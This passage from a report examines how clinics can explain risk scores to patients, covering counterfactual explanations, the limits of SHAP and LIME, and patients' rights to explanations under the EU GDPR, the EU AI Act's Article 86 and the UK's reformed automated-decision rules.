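Many counterfactuals are possible, so the clinic has to choose which to give. A 62-year-old with a blood pressure of 156 would also have received a letter. Software that searches for the smallest change to the score might report only the blood pressure, since a rise of 11 units changes the log-odds less than smoking does. The clinic should instead start with the entries that are missing or most likely to be wrong, which for this patient means the smoking entry.

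### Why a weight is not a promise

Lowering blood pressure to 120 may not remove the 6.8 points it added to a patient's risk, although a patient who reads that figure may conclude that it would. The formula does give 10.0% for an otherwise identical person with a blood pressure of 120, but the weight it uses for blood pressure comes from other people's records. People with high blood pressure may also have exercised less, eaten differently or had other illnesses, and the weight includes whatever those differences contributed. Treatment lowers blood pressure but leaves many of those differences unchanged. To find out how much treatment helps, researchers have to compare people who receive it with similar people who do not.

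For example, if a smoker with this patient's other data quits today and the clinic changes the smoking entry to "no", the score immediately falls from 28.9% to 16.8%, even though the smoker's arteries have not yet changed.

Patients could even be harmed if they treated a factor's effect on the score as advice. In the QCancer example, a body mass index of 30.6, which is in the obese range, lowers the predicted risk of cancer by 2.2 points, but this is not a reason to gain weight. The prediction may be lower because people with this cancer often lose weight before doctors find it.

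*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects mistakes of this kind from published research. Some researchers treat a factor's contribution as the cause of the prediction, and others assume that the factor with the larger contribution matters more for the disease itself. Patients are unlikely to do better without help. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an automated credit decision, and four of them took a factor's current contribution as evidence of what would happen if that factor changed.

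The clinic can avoid the problem by making claims about its software, not about the patient's body. It can truthfully say "With a reading of 161, we would have invited you", but the formula cannot support a medical claim such as "Bringing your blood pressure down to 120 will reduce your risk to 10%."

### What becomes harder with a machine-learned model

Many inputs to a larger model overlap. Suppose the clinic's model used long-term blood sugar as well as a diabetes diagnosis. High blood sugar and a diagnosis usually occur together, so the model could give nearly all the weight to either one, or half to each, and its predictions would be almost equally accurate. But depending on the weights, the patient's explanation could name diabetes as the main reason for their score or barely mention it.

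Changing one of these inputs alone also describes a patient who is unlikely to exist. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) let people adjust weight, age and smoking in a model that predicts diabetes. Cholesterol stayed fixed when the weight changed, which is unrealistic and may have given the model inputs outside the range of its training data. One participant lowered the weight and saw the predicted risk rise.

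Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that a counterfactual algorithm might generate advice for an overweight young patient to exercise less, because it treats each factor as independent. They recommend checking its suggestions against rules based on medical knowledge.

Anyone can read the contributions on the log-odds scale directly from the invented formula. For a complex model, analysts usually estimate them with a post-hoc method, which examines the finished model from the outside. SHAP and LIME are two such methods. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), small changes in how LIME generates these copies can produce different explanations for the same patient.

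The simple formula may also fit the model poorly. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how well LIME's formulas reproduced a model's predictions near each individual. The median fit was 0.545 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about one in five explanations scored below 0.5. Those explanations would give a patient a formula that only loosely resembles the model that produced their score.

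*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, on a model simple enough that the true importance of each factor was known. The researchers compared each method's ranking of the factors with the true ranking. A general version of SHAP put about 86% of pairs of factors in the right order with 25 samples, and over 93% with 500. LIME levelled off at about 81%, however many samples it had, and its list of the ten strongest factors included only about six of the true top ten.

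These rankings describe the model's behaviour across all patients, so they do not show how often an individual explanation is wrong. But if the clinic used LIME to tell the 60-year-old which entries to check, the patient could easily dispute one that hardly affected the score.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a large study in which 84% of practitioners had encountered such conflicts. The methods measure slightly different things, as the two percentage columns above do, so a conflict does not always mean that somebody made a mistake.

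Doctors also can't reliably infer how age affects a patient's risk score just because similar patients have similar explanations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a doctor who sees that patients of about 43 all have similar negative SHAP values for age, and that the values rise with age. The doctor would probably conclude that an older patient would have a higher predicted risk. That would be right in an additive model, in which each factor has its own separate effect, but in a complex model the values can follow the same pattern even when changing a patient's age affects the predicted risk differently.

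A hospital can avoid some of this by changing entries in the patient's record and rerunning the actual model, but it still has to know which changes are worth trying. With hundreds of inputs, it may miss the important one.

The hospital's findings apply only to the version of the model it ran. Suppose the clinic updates its score next year because heart attacks have become less common, and lowers the starting value from −6.0 to −6.3. At 65, the patient would then have a risk of 16.1% instead of 20.6% and would not receive a letter. Even without an update, a fall in blood pressure to 140 would reduce the risk at 65 to 17.5%. If the clinic mentions the age of 65, it should say that this describes the March decision and does not guarantee an appointment in five years.

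### How well people understand explanations

Patients may not understand a result even when the model behind it is simple. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) analysed feedback on a public tool that uses a form of logistic regression to predict the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment. Of 48 patients, 22% had difficulty understanding the results, while all 14 health professionals found them clear.

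Apart from display problems, the patients most often asked why the tool had left something out. One patient with severe endometriosis assumed that her real chances were lower than predicted. The developers had data on endometriosis but did not use it because it did not significantly improve the prediction, and the tool did not include this explanation. A method that divides a score among the factors in the model cannot explain why another factor was left out. The prevention clinic's patients may well ask about family history, which the invented score does not use.

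Ngai and colleagues found more basic problems among their 15 participants, who had an average age of 28 and mostly came from a science or technology background. Some did not know whether the percentage referred to having diabetes now or developing it later. One wondered whether it covered the next ten years or a whole lifetime. Several found the chart of contributions hard to read. Older patients with less technical training might well struggle more.

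People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Six of the nine participants whom Ngai and colleagues could compare understood more than they thought. Sivaprasad and colleagues found the opposite in a survey of 11 people with experience of fertility treatment, who rated their understanding at 0.86 on average but scored 0.76 on a test. Both groups are tiny, but the findings are a good reason for a clinic to ask patients what the letter means instead of whether it was clear.

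Satisfaction with an explanation is an even weaker guide to whether people understand it. In *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Vande Kerckhove and colleagues (2026) showed 1,252 people a well-being score with different explanations or none. Every type of explanation increased satisfaction, and visual and interactive ones increased it most. The experiment did not test whether participants understood the explanations correctly.

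In a 2026 online experiment by Xuan and colleagues, 316 people, mostly without technical training, saw explanations of a credit score. Those who received only a chart of each factor's contribution to the score correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from the chart. They recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable questions, such as those about the effect of increasing a factor, as unanswerable. This rose to 65.7% with a chatbot that pointed out the chart's limits and supplied a more suitable explanation. A letter to a patient cannot respond to questions as a chatbot does, but it can include a sentence about what its figures do not mean.

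The evidence for counterfactuals is weaker than their popularity suggests. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI prediction. Showing people the importance of each feature or a single counterfactual did not significantly improve their estimates compared with no explanation. Showing them a range of values did, but none of the explanations made people better at guessing what the AI would predict for other houses. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations.

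Participants in both experiments had to learn something about a model or use it to make a judgement, whereas the 60-year-old patient has to notice one wrong or missing fact about themselves. "We have no record of whether you smoke" should be easier to use than a counterfactual about a stranger's house. The clinic could still borrow the idea of a range and write "a reading of 161 or higher" instead of "a reading of 161".

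An explanation of a risk score should include the factors that a patient cannot change. In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, patients generally wanted to see all the factors, including these. They also needed labels they could understand, which hospital records often lack.

### Simple models or opaque ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that post-hoc explanations are inadequate for high-stakes decisions and that organisations should use interpretable models from the start. Tests of LIME, a method for generating post-hoc explanations, support her argument. A patient cannot contest a decision effectively if the explanation names the wrong factors.

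The main argument for using an opaque model is that it may find more of the people who need care. Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues, who chose a simple model, acknowledge that flexible models can capture patterns that simple ones miss. Doctors also prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help.

Suppose that 800 of the clinic's 10,000 patients will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and that the clinic can invite 1,500 people. It reaches 400 of the 800 if it uses the simple score and 440 if it uses an opaque model. If treatment prevents a quarter of the events, using the opaque model prevents ten more. Suppose also that 100 smokers miss an invitation because of a blank field, and that a clear explanation leads 20 of them to correct it. If each of the 20 has a 28.9% risk, treating them prevents between one and two events. On these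 figures, better predictions prevent more heart attacks and strokes than a better explanation does.

But the clinic could ask all its patients about smoking before calculating any scores. Even with the simple formula, it would then reach all 100 smokers and prevent about seven events. A more complete record may provide much of the advantage of a more complicated model.

The clinic should also check that the figure of 40 additional patients is accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* attributes the high accuracy reported in its field to leakage. Leakage occurs when a model's inputs reveal the answer, for instance if a model "predicts" heart disease partly from a question about heart medication. Before choosing an opaque model, the clinic should compare both models on the same recent patients, using only the information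 it would have had when scoring them. An easily explained score needs the same test, because patients gain little from understanding a formula that is wrong.

An additive model is a compromise between the invented formula and an opaque model. It can let risk rise slowly with age up to 60 and steeply afterwards, which the formula cannot do, and still show exactly how much age contributed to a patient's score. If an additive model is clearly less accurate than an opaque one, the clinic would do better to use the opaque model to advise a nurse than to let it send the letters. The Dutch draft guidance would also make it hard to defend an opaque model for automated decisions.

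### A letter to the patient

The letter below combines the explanations that work best for this patient. It leaves out the formula, which the clinic can enclose as a points table for anyone who wants to check the result. It also leaves out the blood pressure of 161, because a patient who reads the letter only once might mistake that number for a target.

| Letter | Requirement |
|---|---|
| In March, our software decided not to send you an invitation to a check-up, and no member of staff reviewed that decision. | Article 15(1)(h): the existence of an automated decision |
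| It estimated your chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years at 16.8%, and we invite people at 20% or more. | Article 15(1)(h): the logic involved; the estimate is also the patient's own personal data |
| It used your age (60), your upper blood pressure reading (150) and your diabetes, and it counted you as a non-smoker because your record does not say whether you smoke. | The Court's requirement that the patient can understand which data the clinic used |
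| A 50-year-old non-smoker with a reading of 120 and no diabetes would have a risk of 2.9%; your diabetes raised your estimate the most, followed by your blood pressure and your age. | How the clinic used the data; the Dutch draft asks for the weight of each factor |
| If your record had said that you smoke, your estimate would have been above 20% and we would have invited you. | The counterfactual that the Court thought could be sufficient |
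| These figures do not show how much your risk would fall if you changed something, and they take no account of your family history. | No separate duty, but it helps to make the explanation intelligible under Article 12(1) |
| Please tell us if anything is wrong or missing, and we will correct your record and calculate your risk again. | Articles 15(1)(e) and 16: the right to have data corrected |
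| You can ask a nurse to review the decision, tell her anything you want her to consider, and challenge the result. | Article 22(3), or the equivalent safeguards in a law that authorises the decision |
| Not getting an invitation does not mean that you are healthy, and you will not get a check-up automatically, but you can book one by calling the clinic. | Article 15(1)(h): the significance and envisaged consequences |
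| You can also complain to the data protection authority. | Article 15(1)(f) |

Before using the letter, the clinic should test it with a few patients of different ages and ask them what they would do next. If fewer than half of the smokers say they would call the clinic, the clinic should move the sentence about smoking to the top.

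## What patients are owed when a clinician decides

Suppose the 60-year-old sees a doctor, who notices the 16.8% on the screen, reads the record and suggests another blood pressure check in a year. The doctor made this decision, so Article 22 does not apply, unless the courts adopt van Kolfschooten's reading and extend the article to some advisory tools. Without Article 22, the GDPR gives the patient no right to have someone else review the decision or to contest it.

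Most clinical scores advise a clinician, who then makes the decision. Mourby, O'Cathaoir and Collin (2021), in *Transparency of machine-learning in healthcare*, expected solely automated decisions to be unusual in medicine because Article 22(4) sets such strict conditions. Most patients with a risk score therefore depend on other rules to find out how the score affected their care.

### "At least in those cases"

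Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) require controllers to disclose Article 22 decisions "and, at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved". "At least" normally introduces a minimum, so on a broad reading the controller must always explain Article 22 decisions and may also have to explain other profiling, including a score that only advises a doctor.

Recital 63 supports this reading. It describes the right of access as covering the logic of "any automatic personal data processing", without mentioning Article 22. Articles 13(2) and 14(2) also describe the information they list as necessary for fair and transparent processing, so a patient could argue that fairness sometimes requires an explanation even when a doctor decides.

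On the narrow reading, the duty to give this information applies only to Article 22 decisions. The Article 29 Working Party calls it "good practice" to give the same information about other profiling, which suggests that the law does not require it. *Den registreredes rettigheder ved fuldautomatiserede afgørelser efter GDPR artikel 22*, a Danish master's thesis (Sønderborg and Bredkjær, 2026), follows commentators who think controllers need to give the information in these lists only where it makes sense, so a controller that makes no automated decisions does not have to tell people about them.

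The phrase may also be left over from the 1995 directive, which gave people access to the logic of automatic processing "at least" for automated decisions. That made sense in a directive, because each country implemented it through its own law and could go further. The GDPR applies directly, so the same words now suggest a wider duty without defining it.

The narrow reading of Article 15(1)(h) seems better. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the EU derived the right to an explanation largely from the right to contest an automated decision. A patient whose doctor made the decision has no right to contest it on that basis, so this part of the Court's reasoning does not help them. But the Court has not ruled on which reading is correct, and a patient left off a nurse's list has a better case for the broad reading than one who can ask the doctor directly.

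### What the GDPR still requires

*A right to explanation* (2024), by the British health policy think tank PHG Foundation, describes two routes to an explanation under the GDPR: the rules on Article 22 decisions and the general principle of transparency in Article 5(1)(a). The transparency principle covers all processing of personal data, whoever makes the decision.

The same provision requires processing to be fair. According to recital 60, people should be told that they are being profiled and what the consequences are. A clinic whose doctors use the invented score should therefore mention it in its privacy notice, and say whether the score only appears on the doctor's screen or also determines whose records a nurse reads. The fairness principle does not specify how much detail a patient should get. A patient would struggle to use it to demand the weight for diabetes, but could more easily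 use it against a clinic that never told anyone it was scoring them.

The patient has a more definite right of access under Article 15. The 16.8%, the blood pressure reading and the diabetes diagnosis are all personal data, so the patient can ask for a copy of them even if a doctor made the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a dispute over a German dentist's records that a patient is entitled to a free first copy without giving a reason. The patient in that case wanted to check whether the dentist had made mistakes.

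A copy of the data does not explain how the score works. The formula's weights do not relate to the individual patient, so they are not the patient's personal data. A patient whose copy shows "risk 16.8%, smoking: no entry" might assume that the blank field is harmless unless they know that smoking affects the score.

The patient can then use the rules on accuracy. Article 5(1)(d) requires the clinic to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 lets the patient have incomplete data completed. If the patient says they smoke, the clinic has to consider adding this to the record. The GDPR does not expressly require the clinic to recalculate the score, but a clinic that left 16.8% in the record, knowing that the formula now gives 28.9%, would have trouble defending that record as accurate. The patient cannot use Article 16 to replace the estimate with one they prefer, because feeling well does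 not make a correctly calculated risk inaccurate.

Patients may also have a wider right to an explanation outside EU law. PHG Foundation (2023) lists Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, as another possible source of a duty to explain. Its Article 9 entitles people to know the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated. However, the convention requires states to put its provisions into their own laws, so a patient could not rely on it directly against a clinic.

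### Information before treatment

Mourby and colleagues distinguish between health care decisions that software makes alone, decisions that clinicians make, such as a diagnosis, and decisions that patients make about their own treatment. They accept that the GDPR requires less transparency when a clinician decides. But they argue that patients and clinicians need understandable reasons for a model's result in all three cases. For patients' own decisions, they base this argument on health law instead of the GDPR.

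The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU protects free and informed consent in medicine. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine that many but not all EU countries have ratified, requires doctors to inform patients about a treatment's purpose, nature, consequences and risks. National laws contain the details. Mourby and colleagues compare the UK, Ireland, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and conclude that health law requires information tailored to the patient, depending on how serious the risk is and how much the patient wants to know.

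Suppose the doctor in the invented case offers the 60-year-old patient tablets that reduce the risk by a quarter. The doctor could say, "Of 1,000 people like you, about 168 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. If all 1,000 take these tablets, about 126 will." The patient also needs to hear about side effects and other options. The doctor can explain all of this without mentioning log-odds. But if the patient asks whether the estimate includes their father's heart attack at 50, the doctor must know that the formula has no input for family history.

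This requirement applies to the clinician as well as the software. According to Mourby and colleagues, clinicians who give advice based even partly on a model must understand the medically relevant factors behind its result well enough to tailor the information they give the patient. A doctor who knows only that the risk score is 16.8% cannot do this, because the patient may ask why it is so high or whether it would change if they stopped smoking.

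The reply is that consent has never required a full account of how medicine works. Doctors make some diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives, and patients can still validly consent to treatment. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare*, an article mainly about Britain's National Health Service, argues that existing standards of consent are adequate and that evaluating and regulating AI protects patients better than a more demanding consent process.

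A patient deciding whether to take tablets needs to know how large the benefit is and how reliable the estimate is. A well-tested score can provide both without anyone explaining its inner workings. But the doctor needs at least a list of the inputs to find out that this patient's smoking field is blank, because testing the score on thousands of patients would not reveal that.

It is less clear whether the doctor must mention the software at all. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) examines the argument that patients should know because such systems are risky. Proponents cite risks such as adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a system give a wrong result by feeding it manipulated data that looks genuine. The article rejects a general duty to disclose and warns that such a duty could help hospitals avoid responsibility when a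 system causes harm.

The risk argument is stronger for software that reads scans than for a formula with four inputs, since anyone can check an input such as a blood pressure reading of 150. An empty field is much more likely to cause an error than an attack is. A doctor who knows that the patient's smoking status is missing should say so. That would help the patient more than hearing that a computer did the calculation.

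Consent has a more basic limit for patients whom a score does not select, because the duty to inform arises when a doctor proposes treatment. If the doctor offers the 60-year-old nothing, there may be no treatment to consent to, and a patient whom the clinic never invited has no consultation. The Oviedo Convention also entitles people to know information collected about their health, so the patient could ask for the score, but only if they knew it existed.

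Negligence law may help later. PHG Foundation includes it among the rules that can create a duty to explain, along with medical device law, administrative law and human rights instruments. If the 60-year-old had a heart attack after a doctor relied on the 16.8% score without asking about smoking, the doctor might have to justify that in court, but the explanation would come too late to change the patient's treatment.

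### The right in Article 86 of the AI Act

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on AI systems. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, but the AI Act has an article on it, Article 86, headed "Right to explanation of individual decision-making".

*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives anyone affected by certain decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main basis for the decision. The deployer, meaning the body that uses the system under its authority, such as a hospital, must provide the explanation, not the company that developed the software.

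Sønderborg and Bredkjær break Article 86 down into four conditions:

- A high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one used for critical infrastructure, must have produced the output.
- There must be a decision about the person, which can come from a company as well as a public authority.
- The deployer must have made that decision on the basis of the output.
- The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

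The third condition makes the biggest difference to medicine because the decision does not have to be solely automated. A nurse can read the record, think carefully and still owe the patient an explanation of how the score influenced the decision. Even a decision that goes against the score may meet the condition. Sønderborg and Bredkjær discuss a bank employee who refuses a loan despite a good credit score, and point out that the customer has an obvious interest in knowing why the employee did not follow the score.

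The output must influence the decision, but how much is uncertain. The article says "on the basis of", but recital 171 refers to a decision based "mainly" on the output. If a doctor spends 20 minutes examining a patient and glances at the 16.8% at the end, it is hard to argue that the decision is based mainly on the score. A nurse who considers only patients at or above 20% relies on the score far more.

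Lawyers also disagree about the words "they consider". Sønderborg and Bredkjær report that Metikoš and Ausloos let the affected person judge whether the effect is significant. In their commentary on the Act, Brkan and Vilfan doubt that the Court of Justice of the EU will accept a purely subjective test, because deployers could not predict when they would owe an explanation.

A sensible middle position is to let the person's own view determine whether the effect is harmful, but still require the effect to be comparable in weight to a legal one. The 60-year-old would have to show that missing a check-up mattered about as much as, for example, losing a benefit, but not that it damaged their health.

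The required explanation also includes the clinician's reasoning, which a list of the factors behind the score would leave out. If a nurse turned down a patient whose score was above the threshold, a useful answer might be: "The software estimated your risk at 20.6% and put you on a list. A nurse then saw that you had a heart check in April, and decided not to invite you again this year."

Brkan and Vilfan also ask whether deployers will know enough about their supplier's software to explain it clearly, since many errors come from training data or design choices that deployers do not control. Article 13 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output. Those instructions should be enough for a formula with four inputs, but Brkan and Vilfan note that even developers find deep neural networks hard to explain.

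### Which clinical scores are on the list

The first condition excludes many clinical scores. Annex III lists uses, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current version. Three entries in the annex concern health. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use, or others use on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public services, including health care. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Point 5(d) includes systems that triage emergency patients by how urgently they need care.

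The invented score is a formula with five fixed numbers, so it may not count as an AI system under the Act. An AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some systems that use established methods such as logistic regression. The formula can still produce an Article 22 decision, as a neural network can. The table assumes that the clinic uses a machine-learned version that does count as an AI system.

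| Use of the score | Listed in Annex III? |
|---|---|
| A doctor looks at it during an appointment | No |
| A public health authority uses it to choose whom to invite | Arguably, under point 5(a) |
| A private clinic uses it to choose which of its own members to invite | No, unless it acts for a public authority |
| An emergency department uses a version of it to decide whom to treat first | Yes, under point 5(d) |
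| A health insurer uses it to set a premium | Yes, under point 5(c) |

In the first case, the score is probably a medical device. The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on guidance, defines medical device software as software intended to fulfil a medical purpose, alone or in combination (MDCG, 2025). Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, medical purposes include predicting disease. If the score is an AI system, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if an independent body must assess the device before it goes on the market.

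But Article 86 applies only to the systems in Annex III, while medical devices become high-risk through Annex I, a separate list of product safety laws. A score can therefore be high-risk without giving the patient a right to an explanation. Emergency triage software may also be a medical device, but Article 86 covers it because Annex III lists it too.

Oddly, a patient can demand an explanation when an authority uses AI to allocate places on a programme, but not when a doctor uses the same AI to help decide on treatment. The difference may be justified because a patient in treatment can ask the doctor, and device rules already require evidence that the software works. But neither access to a doctor nor the device rules guarantee that the patient learns what role the score played.

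The second case is the hardest to classify. In a Finnish master's thesis, *The Fundamental Right to Healthcare in the Age of Predictive Health AI*, Meritähti (2025) argues that point 5(a) directly covers systems that search patient data for people at risk and offer them care. Meritähti also cites recital 58, which refers to systems that determine whether authorities should grant, deny or reduce services, and to people who depend on such services because of age or illness.

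That is too broad as a general rule. If anyone can book a check-up without a letter, sending a patient a reminder does not evaluate their eligibility, so the invented score would probably not come under point 5(a). But if the authority reserves places for people at or above 20%, the score determines who qualifies, even if the authority calls the offer an invitation, and it would come under point 5(a).

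The supplier's description of the product matters too. Annex III covers systems "intended" for the listed uses, and the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, for instance in the instructions or sales materials. A supplier that mentions only estimating heart risk could argue that its product is not intended for deciding eligibility, even if a health authority uses it that way. The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss (2026), a law firm, and the final version may clarify such cases.

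AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, worries that operators could also avoid giving explanations by relying on Article 6(3) of the AI Act. Under that article, a system in a listed high-risk category may avoid high-risk status if, for example, it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. An operator could describe the nurse's list that way, and patients would then lose the right to an explanation.

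The concern is reasonable for many systems, but less so for clinical risk scores. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, and clinical risk scores meet the definition of profiling, which the Act takes from the GDPR. The authority could still argue that the Act does not list its use, but it could not rely on the list being merely preparatory.

### When patients can use Article 86

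The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) and is separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, which is still under negotiation.

The amendment left the text of Article 86 and Annex III unchanged but postponed other parts of the Act on which they depend:

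| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, which includes Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification and main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Classification and main duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

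Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since August 2026, but the rule in Article 6 that makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A patient who asked for an explanation now could point out that Annex III has the heading "High-risk AI systems". The hospital would reply that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III yet, and it probably has the better argument, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed.

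Patients may have to wait even longer if the software is old. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. If a health insurer started using a listed system in October 2027 and the system's design never changed significantly, the insurer's customers might never get a right to an explanation under Article 86.

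Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030. If a health authority started using its invitation software in October 2027, the patient might have to wait until then to ask for an explanation. If the authority introduced a new system in January 2028, the patient could ask immediately.

Patients also need to know that a system is being used. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty has been postponed, so for now patients have to rely on the GDPR's rules on fairness and transparency to find out about an advisory score.

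### How the three rights fit together

Under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two specific exceptions. Under Article 86(3), the Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right. Sønderborg and Bredkjær conclude that if both laws cover a decision, Article 86 entitles the person only to information that the GDPR does not already require.

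| Right | Trigger | Content | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Protection from such decisions unless an exception applies; with it, safeguards such as human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Controller |
| Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Request about an Article 22 decision, and arguably about other profiling | Meaningful information about the logic involved, the significance and the envisaged consequences | Controller |
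| Article 86 AI Act | Decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with a similar effect that the person considers harmful | Clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer |

Article 22 can still apply when a hospital's system complies with the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Meritähti describes a debate about whether this leaves any solely automated decisions for Article 22 to cover. It does, because a hospital can use such a system without anyone actually overseeing it.

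Article 86 could make it less important, for explanations, whether a nurse or the software made the decision. Suppose a public authority reserves check-ups for people at or above 20%, and the 60-year-old at 16.8% asks in 2031 why they did not get one. If the authority says software alone made the decision, Article 15(1)(h) requires it to explain the logic. If it says a nurse decided on the basis of the list, Article 86 requires it to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Either way, the patient should learn that the score was too low, and a meaningful answer would also mention that the smoking field was blank.

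## The United Kingdom's separate rule and two NHS risk scores

A patient of an English hospital cannot use Article 86 of the AI Act, because the EU passed the Act after the UK left. The patient can still rely on the "UK GDPR", the version of the GDPR that the UK kept when it stopped applying EU law at the end of 2020. It included Article 22 with its original wording for five years, until Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D.

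The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change applies from 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. A patient who complains about a decision from 2021 therefore still relies on the old Article 22.

### Articles 22A to 22D

The UK version of the GDPR keeps the EU regulation's formal title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), but the two now differ on automated decisions.

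| Point | EU GDPR | UK GDPR since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "solely" automated | No definition | No "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision (22A) |
| Significant decisions without special category data | Prohibited unless a contract, a law or explicit consent justifies them | Allowed with safeguards (22C) |
| Significant decisions using health data | One of those three exceptions, plus explicit consent to the use of the data or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or else a contract or law plus a substantial public interest (22B) |
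| Safeguards | Human intervention, expressing a view, contesting the decision | The same three, plus information about the decision (22C) |
| Power to adjust the rule | None for ministers | Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval (22D) |

A British lender can now let software refuse a loan without relying on one of the old exceptions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and Article 22B(4) rules out one such basis, "recognised legitimate interest", which covers purposes that the law approves in advance. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the UK regulator described the reform as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Public Law Project, a legal charity, had objected to Parliament that the bill would remove the existing right for all decisions except those using special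 category data.

The invented clinic's score uses a blood pressure reading and a diabetes diagnosis, so the clinic would gain little from the reform. It could still send its letters automatically only with explicit consent, or with both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. Under the consent condition, the decision must be based "entirely" on processing to which the patient has explicitly consented, so a form that covered blood pressure, diabetes and smoking but omitted age would not be enough.

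The 60-year-old would be better off in the UK in one respect. Article 22C requires the controller to give a person information about significant automated decisions it has taken about them, even if they do not ask for it. If leaving the patient off the list is such a decision, the clinic has to tell them about it. A clinic that scores 10,000 people and invites 1,000 might then have to inform the other 9,000 too. It could perhaps use a short standard message, since the article does not specify how much detail is required.

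### The regulator's draft guidance

The Information Commission took over the role and powers of the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). The ICO had published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March and consulted on it until 29 May (ICO, 2026). The old guidance stays available until the final version replaces it, and the new guidance will contribute to a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The timetable on the ICO's *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. In mid-November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

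The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists access to medical interventions, and their allocation, among the effects that can make a decision significant. Under the draft, a controller that cannot reliably tell which people a decision will affect significantly should apply the safeguards to everyone. This supports treating the clinic's whole selection as covered.

The ICO also considers that a system makes no decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as a list of accepted payment cards. By the same reasoning, a screening programme that invites all women aged 50 to 69 could fall outside Article 22A. This reasoning would not exempt the clinic's 20% threshold, because the software first has to evaluate each patient.

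The ICO's criteria for human involvement resemble the European ones, including authority, training and a review before the decision takes effect. But the ICO is more explicit that the reviewer must meet them for every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people without a review.

The UK differs most from the EU on which laws can authorise an automated decision. Recital 71 of the EU GDPR refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law, and the law must contain its own safeguards. Under ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), a general statutory or common law power can be enough, even if it does not mention automated decisions, provided that automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it. The controller must be able to show that it is, and must also identify one of the 23 substantial public interest conditions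 in UK law.

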